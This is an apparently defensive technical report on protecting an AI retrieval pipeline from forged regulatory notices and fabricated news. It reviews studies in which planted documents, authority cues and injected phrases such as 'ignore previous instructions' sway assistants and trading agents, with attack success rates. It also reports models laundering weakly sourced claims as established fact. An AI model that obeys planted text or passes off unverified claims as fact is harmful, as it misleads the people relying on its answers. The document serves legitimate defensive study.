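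A small DeepSeek-R1 model answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. A physician's correct endorsement raised this by 38.1 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 35.6 and left the model more confident in its answers. Deference pays if the endorser is right often enough. With a gain $g$ from correct endorsements and a loss $l$ from wrong ones, the endorser must be right with a probability of at least

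$$p > \frac{l}{g + l} = \frac{35.6}{38.1 + 35.6} \approx 48\%.$$

A regulator describing its own deadline passes that test easily. A forger endorses the wrong answer every time, so the model loses the full 35.6 points. The model responds to the physician's title the same way in both cases, so the outcome depends on who wrote the title.

The models in these tests could not reason in writing. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, and unaided accuracy on five-option mathematics questions was 18% to 36%. Reasoning may help somewhat. In search experiments by Yang and colleagues, a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B repeated false answers 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the standard version.

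*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) reports that authority can backfire, but its evidence for this is weak. Four models rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then read a counter-claim attributed to a source, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, with evidence of varying quality. The models mostly moved towards the counter-claim. Their average response moved away from it in only five of the 48 model-claim pairs, and only slightly.

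The study's main analysis finds no consistent backfire. An appendix describes a backfire that is stronger for claims in absolute terms and grows with the source's authority, but it uses the raw change in the rating, which the main analysis corrects. If a model agrees with a claim and then lowers its rating because the WHO disputes it, the source has persuaded the model, but the raw change is negative, as it would be for a backfire on a claim the model had rejected.

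Qi and Lerman also report that models barely changed their ratings of plainly false claims, such as one that 5G signals break bonds in human DNA. But their main measure divides each change by a number that reaches 16 for the strongest source and evidence, so the effects of those look small. Before that division, the WHO's name moved ratings of these claims one to two points towards the falsehood, according to the appendix. Even if models did resist absurd claims, that would not help the bank much, because a 90-day deadline is ordinary.

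### The model judges a label it cannot check

A forged notice contains its own authority cues, as did the false documents that Zhu and colleagues wrote under the names of invented institutions. The open-source agents they tested adopted the false conclusion in 61% of reports when the institution sounded prestigious and 46% when it sounded minor. For Gemini Deep Research, the figures were 54% and 8%. Presentation had an even larger effect on the open-source agents, which adopted the false conclusion 61% of the time when the documents were written like research papers and 38% when they were written like social media posts.

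Five models with web search, three of which also powered the open-source agents, had earlier classified every one of these documents as misleading. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found the same gap in logic problems, where models went on to use 93% to 100% of the suggested answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. Asking the model whether a notice looks genuine is therefore a poor safeguard, even when the model answers correctly.

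For a careful forgery, the text may not contain the answer at all. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a document with the regulator's letterhead is genuine:

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{letterhead})}{P(\text{forged} \mid \text{letterhead})} = \frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{forged})} \times \frac{P(\text{letterhead} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{letterhead} \mid \text{forged})}.$$

A forger who wants a fake notice to pass will copy the letterhead, so a letterhead is about as likely to appear on a forged notice as on a real one and provides almost no information. The same is true of the reference number, the house style, the word "verified" and anything else a forger can reproduce. Kawada and Kellis reach this conclusion formally by separating claimed provenance from authenticated provenance. Establishing a text's origin requires something the writer doesn't control, such as a tag that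 a program checks outside the conversation.

The pipeline should therefore set each document's source label from metadata it has verified, and text inside a document should never set or raise that label. Verified metadata includes the address from which the crawler fetched a page over an authenticated connection, the account that uploaded a file, and a valid digital signature. A PDF's author field, a web page's publisher tag and a file's name don't qualify, because whoever made the file also wrote them.

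A pipeline can safely let a document lower its own trust label. If a page is marked as a draft for consultation, the pipeline can treat it as one, since an attacker gains nothing by making a forgery less trusted. But the pipeline must not let one document lower another's label, because an attacker could then forge a notice that the real rule has been withdrawn.

Even without attackers, page text can make models worse at judging a source's authority. Yao and colleagues asked five models to rank websites by authority, using the links between sites as the reference. The models usually ranked lists of sites better from the domain name alone than with page text added. When Qwen3-8B scored a list, adding the text lowered its correlation with the reference from 0.67 to 0.29. Text helped when the models compared two sites of nearly equal authority.

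### The forged letterhead under this rule

Suppose the forged 90-day notice arrives as an attachment to a client's letter, and an employee uploads both. If the pipeline uses a language model to read each file and fill in the issuer, it would record the regulator, because the regulator's name is on the letterhead. The pipeline would then attach that name to every chunk of the notice, and the officer would see an official source beside the wrong deadline.

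Under the rule, the intake code checks which channel the file came through and records "client upload, origin unverified", along with the employee's account and the time. It copies that label to every chunk. The letterhead stays in the text but doesn't affect the label. When the officer asks about the deadline, the search may return both the forged notice and the real rule, but only the real rule carries the regulator's label. The program can then leave out the upload or show the officer that an unverified file conflicts with the real rule. To change the label, the forger would have to break into the regulator's site or defeat the check on the document's origin.

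The rule protects the label, but a model may still give it too little weight. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to search results that contained false answers. A "Low" label reduced the use of those answers in every model they tested, but it was only a partial remedy. Instructions to verify the results also helped, with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct. A forged notice can also imitate the pipeline's own label, and the model receives both in the same stream of text. Code outside the model therefore has to act on the stored label, for example when ranking passages or deciding which ones the model may see.

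Any passage of the notice that reaches the model also keeps its official tone. Researchers have tried removing such credibility cues from fake news before a model reads it, but removing them from the notice wouldn't correct the false deadline.

A correct source label doesn't guarantee that a document is true or current. The regulator can publish a mistake, someone can alter its website, and an old rule's label stays correct after a new rule replaces it. A genuine document can also be marked as unverified. If a client forwards a real notice that the crawler missed, the system will label it unverified until someone finds the original.

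Labels can also disappear after intake. If an assistant summarises the client's file and saves the summary as an internal note, the 90-day deadline may later appear to come from the bank itself. *LaunderBench* defines the "laundering rate" as the share of test scenarios in which an agent presents a poorly sourced or circular claim as established fact. To prevent this, the pipeline has to treat a summary as a document too, and give it a label no higher than the lowest among its sources.

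## Checking that a regulatory document is authentic

Before intake code labels a document as the regulator's, it has to check that the document came over a channel the regulator controls, that the text is exactly what the issuer published, that the issuer had the authority to make it binding, and that it is in force today. A document can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, a genuine proposal to lengthen the filing deadline to 90 days would come from the right website with its text intact, but an assistant that quoted it as the current rule could cause a late filing.

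| Question | Check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right channel? | TLS connection to a host on an exact list | Someone has taken over the host, or it carries other people's text |
| Exact text? | The issuer's digital signature or seal, or a hash from a separate trusted source | The text is a draft, a proposal or an old rule |
| Authority? | The document's entry and category in the official register | A later document has changed it |
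| In force? | Effective date and later amendments in the register | A court order that the register doesn't carry |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's exact contents. Changing a single number in the file, such as 30 to 90, changes the hash completely, so two matching hashes show that two files are identical. The comparison is only useful if one hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't modify, because anyone who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash posted beside it.

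A digital signature avoids that problem. The issuer combines the hash $H(d)$ of a document $d$ with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the result $\sigma$ with the matching public key:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{priv}}, H(d)), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{pub}}, H(d), \sigma) = \text{true}.$$

An electronic seal works the same way but identifies an organisation instead of a person. The intake code still needs a record of which public key belongs to the regulator's publisher, because a forger can sign a notice with their own key and the signature will be mathematically valid.

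### What a secure connection proves

When a crawler connects over TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, the server presents a certificate for its domain name. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain (Arntz, 2026, *Attackers hijack country-code domains to impersonate Google and other services*). A valid certificate therefore shows that the crawler has reached whoever controls that name. The owner of a lookalike domain can also get a valid certificate for it.

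Code can guard against lookalike domains by comparing each hostname, character by character, with a list of approved hosts. In *Hundreds of fake government websites target users in Central Asia*, Antoniuk (2026) reported that the security firm F6 had tied more than 360 fraudulent domains to one campaign, which used fake government and news sites to defraud people in Uzbekistan, Belarus and Tajikistan. A crawler that fetches only from listed hosts would not visit any of those domains.

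The list doesn't help once an attacker controls a name on it. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes attacks on three country domains, .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). The attackers got into the infrastructure behind those domains and manipulated the domain name system (DNS), which directs traffic to servers. This let them pass the certificate authorities' checks and obtain genuine certificates for names belonging to Google and other organisations. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* links the hijacks to 32 certificates, a count taken from public logs of issued certificates. An attacker who also redirected a crawler's traffic could serve it any text at the correct address, and the connection would pass every TLS check.

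Google blocked the certificates in its Chrome browser and worked with the authorities to revoke them, but warned that its measures do not "reliably protect non-Chrome users". Most crawlers don't use Chrome, and many of the software libraries they use don't check by default whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Google advises domain owners to monitor the public logs. The bank could also monitor them for its regulators' domains and hold new documents whenever an unexpected certificate appears.

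An attacker can more easily take over a forgotten subdomain. In February 2025, hundreds of addresses advertising pornography and football streams appeared under the domain of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Portal and Burton, of the security firm Infoblox, traced them to a test subdomain whose DNS record still pointed to a Microsoft Azure site that the CDC had abandoned. The hijacker only had to open an Azure account and create a site with the same name. The same group took over subdomains belonging to dozens of major organisations, including the state of Alabama and Australia's health department. It also took over a French government site for the Olympic Games after the government shut the site down without removing its DNS record.

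A crawler that trusts every address ending in the CDC's domain would have accepted those pages, but checking against a list of approved full host names would have blocked them. The crawler must also check the final address after any redirects, because the group used a redirect on the University of Bristol's website to send visitors to a hijacked page elsewhere. Some of the hijacked sites carried copies of legitimate pages, which Portal and Burton think were probably meant to fool automated crawlers.

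Even a listed host can serve an outsider's text if it runs on neglected software. SC Media's *U.S. Army websites defaced in apparent 404 hijacking campaign* (2026) describes political slogans on several Army subdomains, including one belonging to the Army's AI integration centre. The attackers had altered what the sites displayed when a visitor requested a page that didn't exist. The Army said an outside company's old platform hosted the pages. A crawler can avoid collecting such text by fetching only documents listed in the regulator's publication index and discarding error pages.

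Email is no safer. SC Media's *PhantomEnigma campaign hijacks Brazilian government websites for malware delivery* (2026) reports that attackers used more than 20 Brazilian government sites and often sent their messages from compromised mailboxes. Those messages passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the standard checks that an email comes from the domain it names. If the bank's regulator sends bulletins by email, the pipeline should respond to each one by checking the official register, and should not index the attachment as the regulator's.

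The hijackers in these cases wanted to spread scams, malware or slogans. None of the incidents involved false regulatory text aimed at a retrieval system, so we can't tell from them how often anyone tries that. But they show that outsiders regularly get their own content onto government hosts, which is the only access an attacker is assumed to have in the poisoning experiments.

### Official accounts and other people's text

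The best-documented false regulatory announcement came from the X account of the SEC, the US securities regulator. According to the SEC (2024), an intruder took control of the account shortly after 4 pm on 9 January 2024 by persuading a phone company to transfer the number linked to it, then resetting the password. Staff had asked X to switch off the account's second login check six months earlier and had not turned it back on.

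At 4:11 pm the intruder posted that the SEC had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. The chair denied it from his account at 4:26, and the SEC posted a correction from its account at 4:42. According to the Department of Justice, the price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction. A pipeline that collected the SEC's posts every ten minutes would have indexed the announcement before anyone denied it. A plausibility check would probably have let it through too, since markets were expecting the approval, which the SEC granted the next day.

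The SEC publishes its decisions on exchange rules first on its website and then in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices. It uses social media only to repeat announcements it has already made on its website. A pipeline can therefore respond to any social media post by checking the website, without indexing the post itself as a decision.

Regulators also publish other people's text on purpose. US agencies invite comments on proposed rules and post many of them on government websites, so a trade association's letter arguing for a 90-day deadline can come from a government host with a valid certificate and pass the channel check. The pipeline has to track which part of the site the file came from and label it as a public comment.

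Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 5—General*, the director of the Federal Register may accept a document only if it is the official action of the agency concerned, and the law bars comments and news items. Appearing in the Register is therefore much better evidence of a document's authority than appearing on an agency's website.

### What official publishers sign

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) digitally signs PDFs that it publishes on govinfo, its document website, including those of the Federal Register. With each signature, GPO attests that the document "has not been altered since it was disseminated by GPO". If anyone changes the file, validation fails. A document with a valid signature can still contain an error that the agency made before publication.

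The EU protects its Official Journal, where it publishes its laws, in a similar way. The electronic edition has had legal effect since July 2013 and now carries a qualified electronic seal, which is one that meets the EU's regulation on electronic identification. *CheckLex*, an online tool from the EU's Publications Office, verifies the seal. A successful check guarantees that the edition is authentic and unchanged since it was sealed. According to EUR-Lex's *Publication of the Official Journal*, the office also publishes the certificates, so a bank can build the check into its own software. Since October 2023 the Journal has appeared as individual acts, each an authentic PDF, which suits a pipeline that handles one file per rule.

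Most developers prefer to avoid PDFs because extracting clean text from them is tedious. *Developer Resources*, from the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), describes a free interface to the eCFR's daily-updated web version of US federal rules, with no access key required. The eCFR's staff have already divided the text into small units and tracked each one over time, which makes the text easier to index. But these convenient formats lack the legal standing of the official editions.

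| Format | Status according to its publisher |
|---|---|
| Federal Register PDF on govinfo | Official edition, with a digital signature |
| Federal Register web and XML text | Unofficial; does not give legal notice to the public |
| eCFR | Informational resource, not an official legal edition |
| EU Official Journal PDF | Authentic and legally effective, with a seal |
| EU consolidated text (a law with its amendments merged in) | "Of documentary value only" |

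A notice at the top of pages on the Federal Register's website, including the Office of the Federal Register's *Public Inspection News* (2015), advises legal researchers to verify the web text against an official edition. The Office's *Federal Register in XML* warns of possible display anomalies in the bulk files and notes that they omit images. If the regulator published a table of deadlines as an image, the chunk made from the XML would leave it out.

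The bigger loss is the signature, which covers one exact PDF and, GPO notes, is lost when text is copied out. Printing a signed file to a new PDF also removes the signature but leaves the visible seal, an eagle with the words "Authenticated U.S. Government Information". Anyone can paste that image onto a forgery. The words of the signature are just as easy to copy. When a parser converts govinfo's PDF of Part 5 to plain text, the signer's title, the time of signing and the whole attestation appear at the end as ordinary lines, which a model would read along with the rules.

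The intake code should therefore verify the signature on the original file before parsing it. It has to confirm that the expected signer signed the file and that the signature covers all of it, because a PDF can contain a signed version followed by later changes. PDF parsers generally extract text without checking any of this. GPO similarly warns that web browsers may display its files without validating the signature.

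A pipeline can still use the convenient web text if it fetches both formats. The Federal Register's website links each document to its official PDF, so the code can verify that PDF, extract its text and compare it with the web version. The PDF text contains page headers and words broken across lines, so hashes of the two texts won't match. But code can remove the headers, rejoin the words and compare every number, date and section reference, which would catch a "30" in one version and a "90" in the other. The bank then indexes the web text and stores the PDF's hash as evidence for it.

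A changed hash doesn't always mean tampering. When a court decision or data protection law requires the EU to remove information from a published Journal, its Publications Office issues a new version with a notice and archives the original. Some official texts are legally valid only on paper. EUR-Lex's *Official Journal* lists three such issues, from 2013, 2014 and 2019, all due to computer failures at the office. A pipeline needs a way to handle such cases manually, or staff will end up switching off the check.

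### Authority and force

Code of Federal Regulations Part 5 sorts everything in the Federal Register into four categories: presidential documents, rules and regulations, proposed rules, and notices. The intake code can copy the category into each chunk's metadata. A proposed rule has a genuine issuer, a valid signature and the regulator's own wording, but it isn't binding yet. The categories also expose some forgeries. The planted document is labeled a notice, but a document that changes an existing rule belongs under rules and regulations.

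Establishing what is in force today is harder, because the most current text is usually not the official one. The eCFR merges amendments into the rules every day, but its guidance is that legal researchers should verify its text against the latest official edition, a list of sections changed since that edition, and the daily Federal Register. In the EU, the consolidated version shows a law with its amendments, but only the original act and the individual amending acts have legal force. The bank will probably want to answer from the merged version and check the sentence with the deadline against the signed documents.

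New documents can also arrive before their metadata. According to EUR-Lex, the Journal's PDF and its signature appear on the day of publication, but the full legal and bibliographic data can take three working days. Until then, an index may hold a new act without any record of which older act it changes. The intake code should mark such a document as incomplete and recheck it. Otherwise, the assistant could retrieve both the old and new deadlines with no way to determine which applies.

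### RAGShield's attestations, tiers and fallback levels

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, turns checks of this kind into a design for government retrieval systems. It borrows from software supply chains, where a build system accepts a component only with a signed record of its origin. Each document $d$ carries an attestation, a signed statement that binds its exact content to a source and a time:

$$\mathcal{A}(d) = \langle h, s, \tau_s, k, t, \sigma \rangle.$$

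Here $h$ is the hash of the document's text after the program strips out hidden characters, $s$ is the source, $\tau_s$ is the source's trust score, $k$ identifies the signing key, $t$ is the time, and $\sigma$ is a signature over the hash, source and time. The intake code recomputes the hash and checks the signature. Patil estimates that processing takes about 6 milliseconds per document, or ten minutes for 100,000 documents.

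The signature covers three items but not the trust score, so an attacker who could edit the stored attestation could raise a public comment's score from 0.3 to 1.0 without invalidating the signature. The intake code can prevent this by looking up the score from the signed source field each time.

The scores follow five trust tiers. The Federal Register and the codified laws and rules get 1.0, agencies' own publications 0.8, audit reports and inter-agency memos 0.6, public comments and released records 0.3, and unsigned or legacy content 0.1. Patil doesn't derive these numbers from data, so they express only an order of preference. The system later uses them to rank passages.

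Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no such attestation, so the design includes fallback levels, each with a maximum score.

| Level | Evidence | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The address, checked over TLS | 0.5 |
| 1 | A hash recorded at intake | 0.6 |
| 2 | Agreement among several official sources | 0.8 |
| 3 | A full signed attestation | 1.0 |

A Federal Register page that the crawler fetched over TLS would get 0.5 instead of 1.0. A public comment would stay at 0.3 even with a valid signature, because the signature proves who sent it but doesn't give the sender any authority.

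Moving from level 0 to level 1 shouldn't raise confidence that the regulator wrote the text. A hash recorded at intake reveals any later change to the stored copy, but if the crawler fetched a forgery, the forgery will match its hash. Level 2 is stronger, though the official sources are often not independent. The eCFR, for example, starts from the same files that produce the print and PDF editions. Comparing these editions would catch tampering on one website but not a mistake in the shared files.

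Level 3 is worth more when the publisher signs, because the attestation then connects the text to the publisher. If the bank's own intake service signs, the attestation proves only that the bank received those bytes from that address at that time, which still helps detect changes inside the bank. GPO offers to sign other agencies' PDFs, so regulators could provide publisher signatures without building their own system. Patil implemented the attestation with simulated signatures but only designed levels 0 to 2, so the levels a bank would mostly rely on today have no test results.

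### What the RAGShield test measured

Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages from Natural Questions, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. Besides the attestation check, RAGShield has content checks that compare each new document with those already in the store. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attacker | No defence | Attestation only | Content checks only | Both |
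|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsider hiding text in a file | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0 | 0 |

The attestation check worked as designed, stopping only those without a valid key. But no attack succeeded in any row of the table when the content checks were used alone, so the table gives no evidence that signatures improve the full system. The attacks were also weak, succeeding only 8% to 13% of the time with no defence, while PoisonedRAG reached 97% on questions from the same collection. Even for attacks this weak, zero successes in 200 questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.9%.

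The comparison with other defences is no more reliable. Patil wrote simplified versions of two of them, RobustRAG and RAGDefender, and notes that the originals may perform differently. The simplified RobustRAG let through at most 0.5% of attacks, which the test can't distinguish from RAGShield's 0%.

The content checks may also work poorly on regulations. One check flags a new document as a possible contradiction if the similarity between its embedding and an authoritative document's is between 0.55 and 0.92, meaning that it covers the same topic in different words. A genuine amendment to the filing rule would often fall in that range and be flagged. The reported false-positive rate of zero appears to come from the 200 questions, not from testing the check on genuine new rules.

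A careful forgery could fall outside the range that this check flags. When Patil changed a single number in existing passages, their average similarity to the originals was 0.9964. A copy of the 30-day rule with 90 in place of 30 would be above the 0.92 limit, so the check would not flag it. The other two checks flag documents that have few close neighbours or lie far from the rest of their topic, and a near-copy has neither property. Patil reports that the checks caught subtle numerical edits in new documents, but those documents presumably differed from the originals in other ways too.

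Patil found that the defence clearly failed in one case, when an insider replaced 20 existing passages with versions that differed by one number, such as 1789 for 1788. These attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time. The content checks examine only new documents, so they treated the altered ones as trusted. Recording each document's hash and rechecking it would expose the change, provided the insider can't also edit the recorded hashes. Attacks also succeeded when passages were poisoned before the defence started, 5.7% of the time with 5% of the passages poisoned and 12.9% with 10% or more. A bank should therefore check its existing documents against official copies before relying on them to judge new ones.

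### Does the bound hold?

Patil also offers a theorem. If a fraction $p$ of the documents in the store have valid attestations, and the attacker can't forge signatures, then

$$\text{ASR} \le (1-p) \times \text{ASR}_{\text{baseline}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and the baseline is the rate without RAGShield. With 90% of documents attested, a 97% success rate would fall to at most 9.7%. That would be a strong reason to attest documents gradually, because each one would lower the risk by a predictable amount.

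The proof relies on the intake refusing every document without a valid signature. An outsider then can't add anything, so new attacks of this kind succeed 0% of the time whether $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1. The inequality is true, but the protection comes entirely from refusing those documents.

If the intake admits some unsigned documents, as the fallback levels would, the inequality can fail badly. Suppose that all 2,681,468 genuine passages in the PoisonedRAG store had attestations, and that the attacker added five unsigned passages for each of the 100 questions. Then $1-p$ is 500 divided by 2,681,968, and the bound comes to

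$$0.000186 \times 97\% \approx 0.018\%.$$

The attack would actually succeed 97% of the time, because attestations don't move planted passages out of the top five unless the system also uses trust in its ranking. Patil states that the bound doesn't depend on such ranking.

In a third case, an old store contains some unsigned documents that an attacker can alter. The formula could hold on average if each answer depended on one document and the attacker picked targets at random, but attackers choose their targets. If the bank has attested 99% of its store and the filing rule is in the other 1%, the answer about the deadline is unprotected. The bank would do better to start with the documents behind its most consequential answers than to aim for a high overall percentage.

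### Government guidance on provenance

In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies advised organisations to take the data for their AI systems from reliable sources, to track its provenance, and to protect it with checksums and digital signatures. The advice covers data used to operate a system as well as to train it, so it applies to a retrieval store. Similarly, GPO (2020) already requires itself to record each document's chain of custody in the document's metadata.

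Patil matches RAGShield's features to 15 controls in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security requirements that the US standards agency NIST maintains for federal systems. Several of the matches are sensible. For example, Patil applies the catalogue's change-control rule by requiring a new attestation whenever anyone alters a document. But Patil's main match, the supply-chain control SA-12, no longer exists in the edition Patil cites. NIST moved SA-12's content to a new family of controls, where SR-4 deals with provenance directly. For controls specific to AI, Patil cites a 2025 concept paper in which NIST proposed overlays, or selections of the general controls adapted to AI systems. A concept paper sets no requirements, so a bank can't use it to claim compliance.

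### The 90-day notice at intake

Suppose the bank's regulator is a US federal agency, and the crawler follows a link to a PDF headed "Notice of extended filing period". The file gives a 90-day deadline, displays the eagle seal and cites a page of the Federal Register. It is hosted on a subdomain that the agency once used for conference registration, and the server has a valid certificate.

The host isn't on the bank's exact list, so the code puts the file in quarantine, where the assistant can't search it. The code then looks for a digital signature but finds only the image of the seal. Next it looks up the cited page on govinfo, where the signed PDF contains a proposed rule in which the agency suggested a 90-day deadline and asked for comments. The forger reused the citation. Finally, the code checks the eCFR and later issues of the Federal Register and finds that the rule still gives 30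 days and no amendment has followed.

The pipeline rejects the notice, keeps the file as evidence and alerts the security team, who can warn the agency about its subdomain. The pipeline admits the genuine proposal under its own label. Other documents about the same deadline would lead to other decisions.

| What arrives | Result of the checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The forged notice | Unlisted host, no signature, citation leads to a different document | Refuse and alert |
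| Signed PDF of the proposed rule | Authentic, not binding | Admit as "proposed, not in force" |
| Signed PDF of a final rule that sets 90 days from 1 March | Authentic and binding from 1 March | Admit with that date; keep answering "30 days" until then |
| Web text of a final rule, with the signed PDF temporarily unavailable | Right host, text unverified | Hold and tell the compliance team |

The case in the last row needs human review, because holding back a genuine document can also do damage. If the final rule shortened the deadline from 30 days to 10, an assistant that waited a week for the signed copy without warning users would keep giving the old deadline, and the bank could file late. The pipeline should therefore show a warning beside any answer about that deadline until someone has compared the new text with an official copy.

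## News feeds and fabricated reports

The intake code can check a regulator's rule against an official edition, but most news has no equivalent. If a news agency reports that police have arrested the chief executive of one of the bank's clients, hours or days may pass before any public record confirms it, and the report is valuable mainly because it comes first. Checks on the channel still work for news but establish less. A secure connection to a newspaper's server shows that the newspaper published an article, but not where it got the story.

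### Who can publish through each channel

The bank licenses a feed from a news agency, which delivers articles from its own server. Newspapers and websites subscribe to the same agency and republish its reports. Through this syndication, one report can appear on hundreds of sites, often with a new headline and sometimes without credit. Press-release services distribute announcements for a fee. An RSS feed is a machine-readable list of a site's latest articles, which a crawler checks every few minutes. Web search can return any page that a search engine has indexed.

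| Channel | Who can get text into it | What delivery shows |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed agency feed | The agency's journalists, and companies whose releases it carries | The agency sent the item |
| Syndicated copy | Whoever supplied the original report | The outlet republished it |
| Press-release service | Anyone who pays and gets past the service's checks | The service accepted the release |
| RSS feed | Anyone who can post on the site, which may include guest writers and advertisers | The site listed the article |
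| Web search | Anyone with a website | The search engine found the page |
| Social media account | Whoever controls the account | The post came from that account |

Zhang and Stadie (2026) note in *One Fabrication Is Enough* that the commercial search services many AI systems use index paid press releases and low-reputation outlets alongside major publishers. They cite a fraudulent release from September 2021, distributed through the well-known press-release service GlobeNewswire, that announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency litecoin. Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. A list of approved hosts would not have kept the release out if it included a site that carries such releases. The intake code has to record whether each item is the outlet's own reporting or a paid announcement, and keep that field with every chunk.

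An outlet's name in an article or video doesn't prove that the outlet produced it, just as a regulator's letterhead doesn't prove that a document came from the regulator. In 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, described a Russian campaign called Matryoshka that made fake reports in the style of Politico and other outlets. The campaign had also impersonated NewsGuard and invented quotations from its co-chief executive.

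A real outlet's account can also carry a false report, as the hijacking of the SEC's account showed. In an older and costlier case, on 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. The attackers controlled the agency's Twitter account but not its wire, so a subscriber who checked the wire and didn't find the story would have had good reason to doubt it. For the same reason, a pipeline should label an agency's social media posts separately from its wire reports.

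### A trading agent that reads fake headlines

To test how an automated reader would handle a post like that one, Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent received a stock's prices and technical indicators along with a block of news, and chose to buy, sell or hold. For each of 15 US stocks, they recorded the agent's decision on ordinary news, then added false text. They counted an attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. Repeating the ordinary case 150 times produced no changes, so random variation can't explain the results.

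Fabricated information changed the decision in 62% of runs, and injected instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" changed it in 14%. Like the false deadline, a false report contains no command for the system to refuse. A quarter of the instruction attacks tried to misuse tools, which this agent didn't have, and excluding those attacks raises the 14% to 16%. The study covered about 10,000 decisions.

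Two fabricated reports of about 30 words each worked on all 15 stocks in every run. One announced the chief executive's arrest, and the other announced the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. Vague claims that the mood around a stock had soured worked 51% of the time. In a separate test with 22 kinds of event, 87% of the changed decisions matched the direction of the false report.

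These rates vary a good deal with the set-up. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that *AutoRedTrader*, another attack on trading agents, got 69% of its fake items as far as the agent's decision but changed only 27% of trades.

The result most relevant to source labels comes from editing the arrest report. Wang and Saxena removed either the named source, such as "federal investigators", or the urgency words, such as "BREAKING". Either edit cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim itself was unchanged. Adding "unconfirmed reports suggest" cut the rate by 60% to 80%. These results fit the earlier experiments on authority cues, but the fall to zero was measured on only one claim about one stock, with five runs per wording. Even if the five runs were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. Wang and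 Saxena also cite a study of forecasting systems in which the claimed publisher made no difference.

Stripping cues such as named sources and "breaking" labels from the feed would not be a usable defence, because genuine breaking news has them too.

The attack worked every time on the three stocks tested, even when the feed mixed the false report with up to 240 other headlines. But the researchers made up those headlines from a pool of twelve items of general market commentary, none about the targeted company. In the poisoning benchmark, correct passages on the same question gave protection. Wang and Saxena leave the equivalent test, with genuine reports that contradict the false one, to future work.

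Larger models resisted some of the attacks. GPT-4o ignored fake panels of technical indicators and fake claims that several sources agreed, presumably because the real indicators in its prompt contradicted them. It still fell for the invented arrest and resignation 93% of the time. Across five attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases, about the same as GPT-4o's 44%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 0% when the false item came in a block marked as adversarial, but 46% when the same items led the feed as ordinary headlines. A bank that tests its own assistant should therefore plant the false items unmarked.

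Attacks on a single agent succeeded 75% of the time. Splitting the work among three analyst agents cut that to 9% when they reported to an aggregator that briefed the trader, but only to 74% when they debated and the trader read the debate. All the analysts read the same feed, so their agreement added no independent evidence about the event. The version with the aggregator may also be slow to act on any dramatic report. None of the tests gave it a true report of an arrest, so they don't show how often it would ignore one.

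### One false article and a forecast

Zhang and Stadie attacked systems that search the news and then forecast stock moves or the outcomes of prediction-market questions on sport, politics and economic releases. Their attacker knows only the question, has no access to the model or the search engine, and publishes a single article, which a language model writes as a wire report of an invented event. They also ran a control that Wang and Saxena's study lacks, replacing the false article with a genuine one.

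When placed first among five passages, the article reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had opposed it and 74% of the market forecasts. Some of these reversals are noise, since a second run without any article reversed 17% of the opposing stock forecasts, and market forecasts made without the article in view reversed 5% of the time.

A genuine article in the same position changed the decision in 22% of stock cases, compared with 64% for a fabricated one. On market questions the figures were 17% and 52%. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the invented claim accounts for most of the effect and the mere arrival of a new document for about a third. The comparison favours the fabricated articles, though, because the researchers wrote them to push a particular forecast. They also used a fabricated stock article only if it had already moved another model in the intended direction, and they did not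 select the genuine articles this way. A true report of an equally dramatic event probably would, and should, move the forecast just as much.

The models could not tell true news from false. Asked about each passage on its own, four models labelled 98% of the fabricated articles as fabricated, and also 46% of the genuine passages. If one article in a thousand in the bank's feed were false, the share of flagged articles that were really false would be

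$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.98}{0.001 \times 0.98 + 0.999 \times 0.46} \approx 0.2\%,$$

or about one in 470. An event after the model's training is equally unfamiliar to it whether or not the event happened.

The article reached the model more often when the system searched more extensively. On a set of 60 stock questions, a system that searched once, combining keywords and embeddings, found it in 17% of runs. Two leading forecasting systems found it in 88% and 90% of runs: the AIA Forecaster, which sends out ten agents with up to six searches each, and a system from xAI that makes eight separate forecasts with its Grok model. In a separate test, raising the number of similar copies in the archive from one to eight raised the single-search system's rate only from 21% to 28%. Four articles that told the same story from different angles, such as earnings news or a price move, raised it from 25%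 to 59%. Having many agents word their questions differently has much the same effect as varying the articles.

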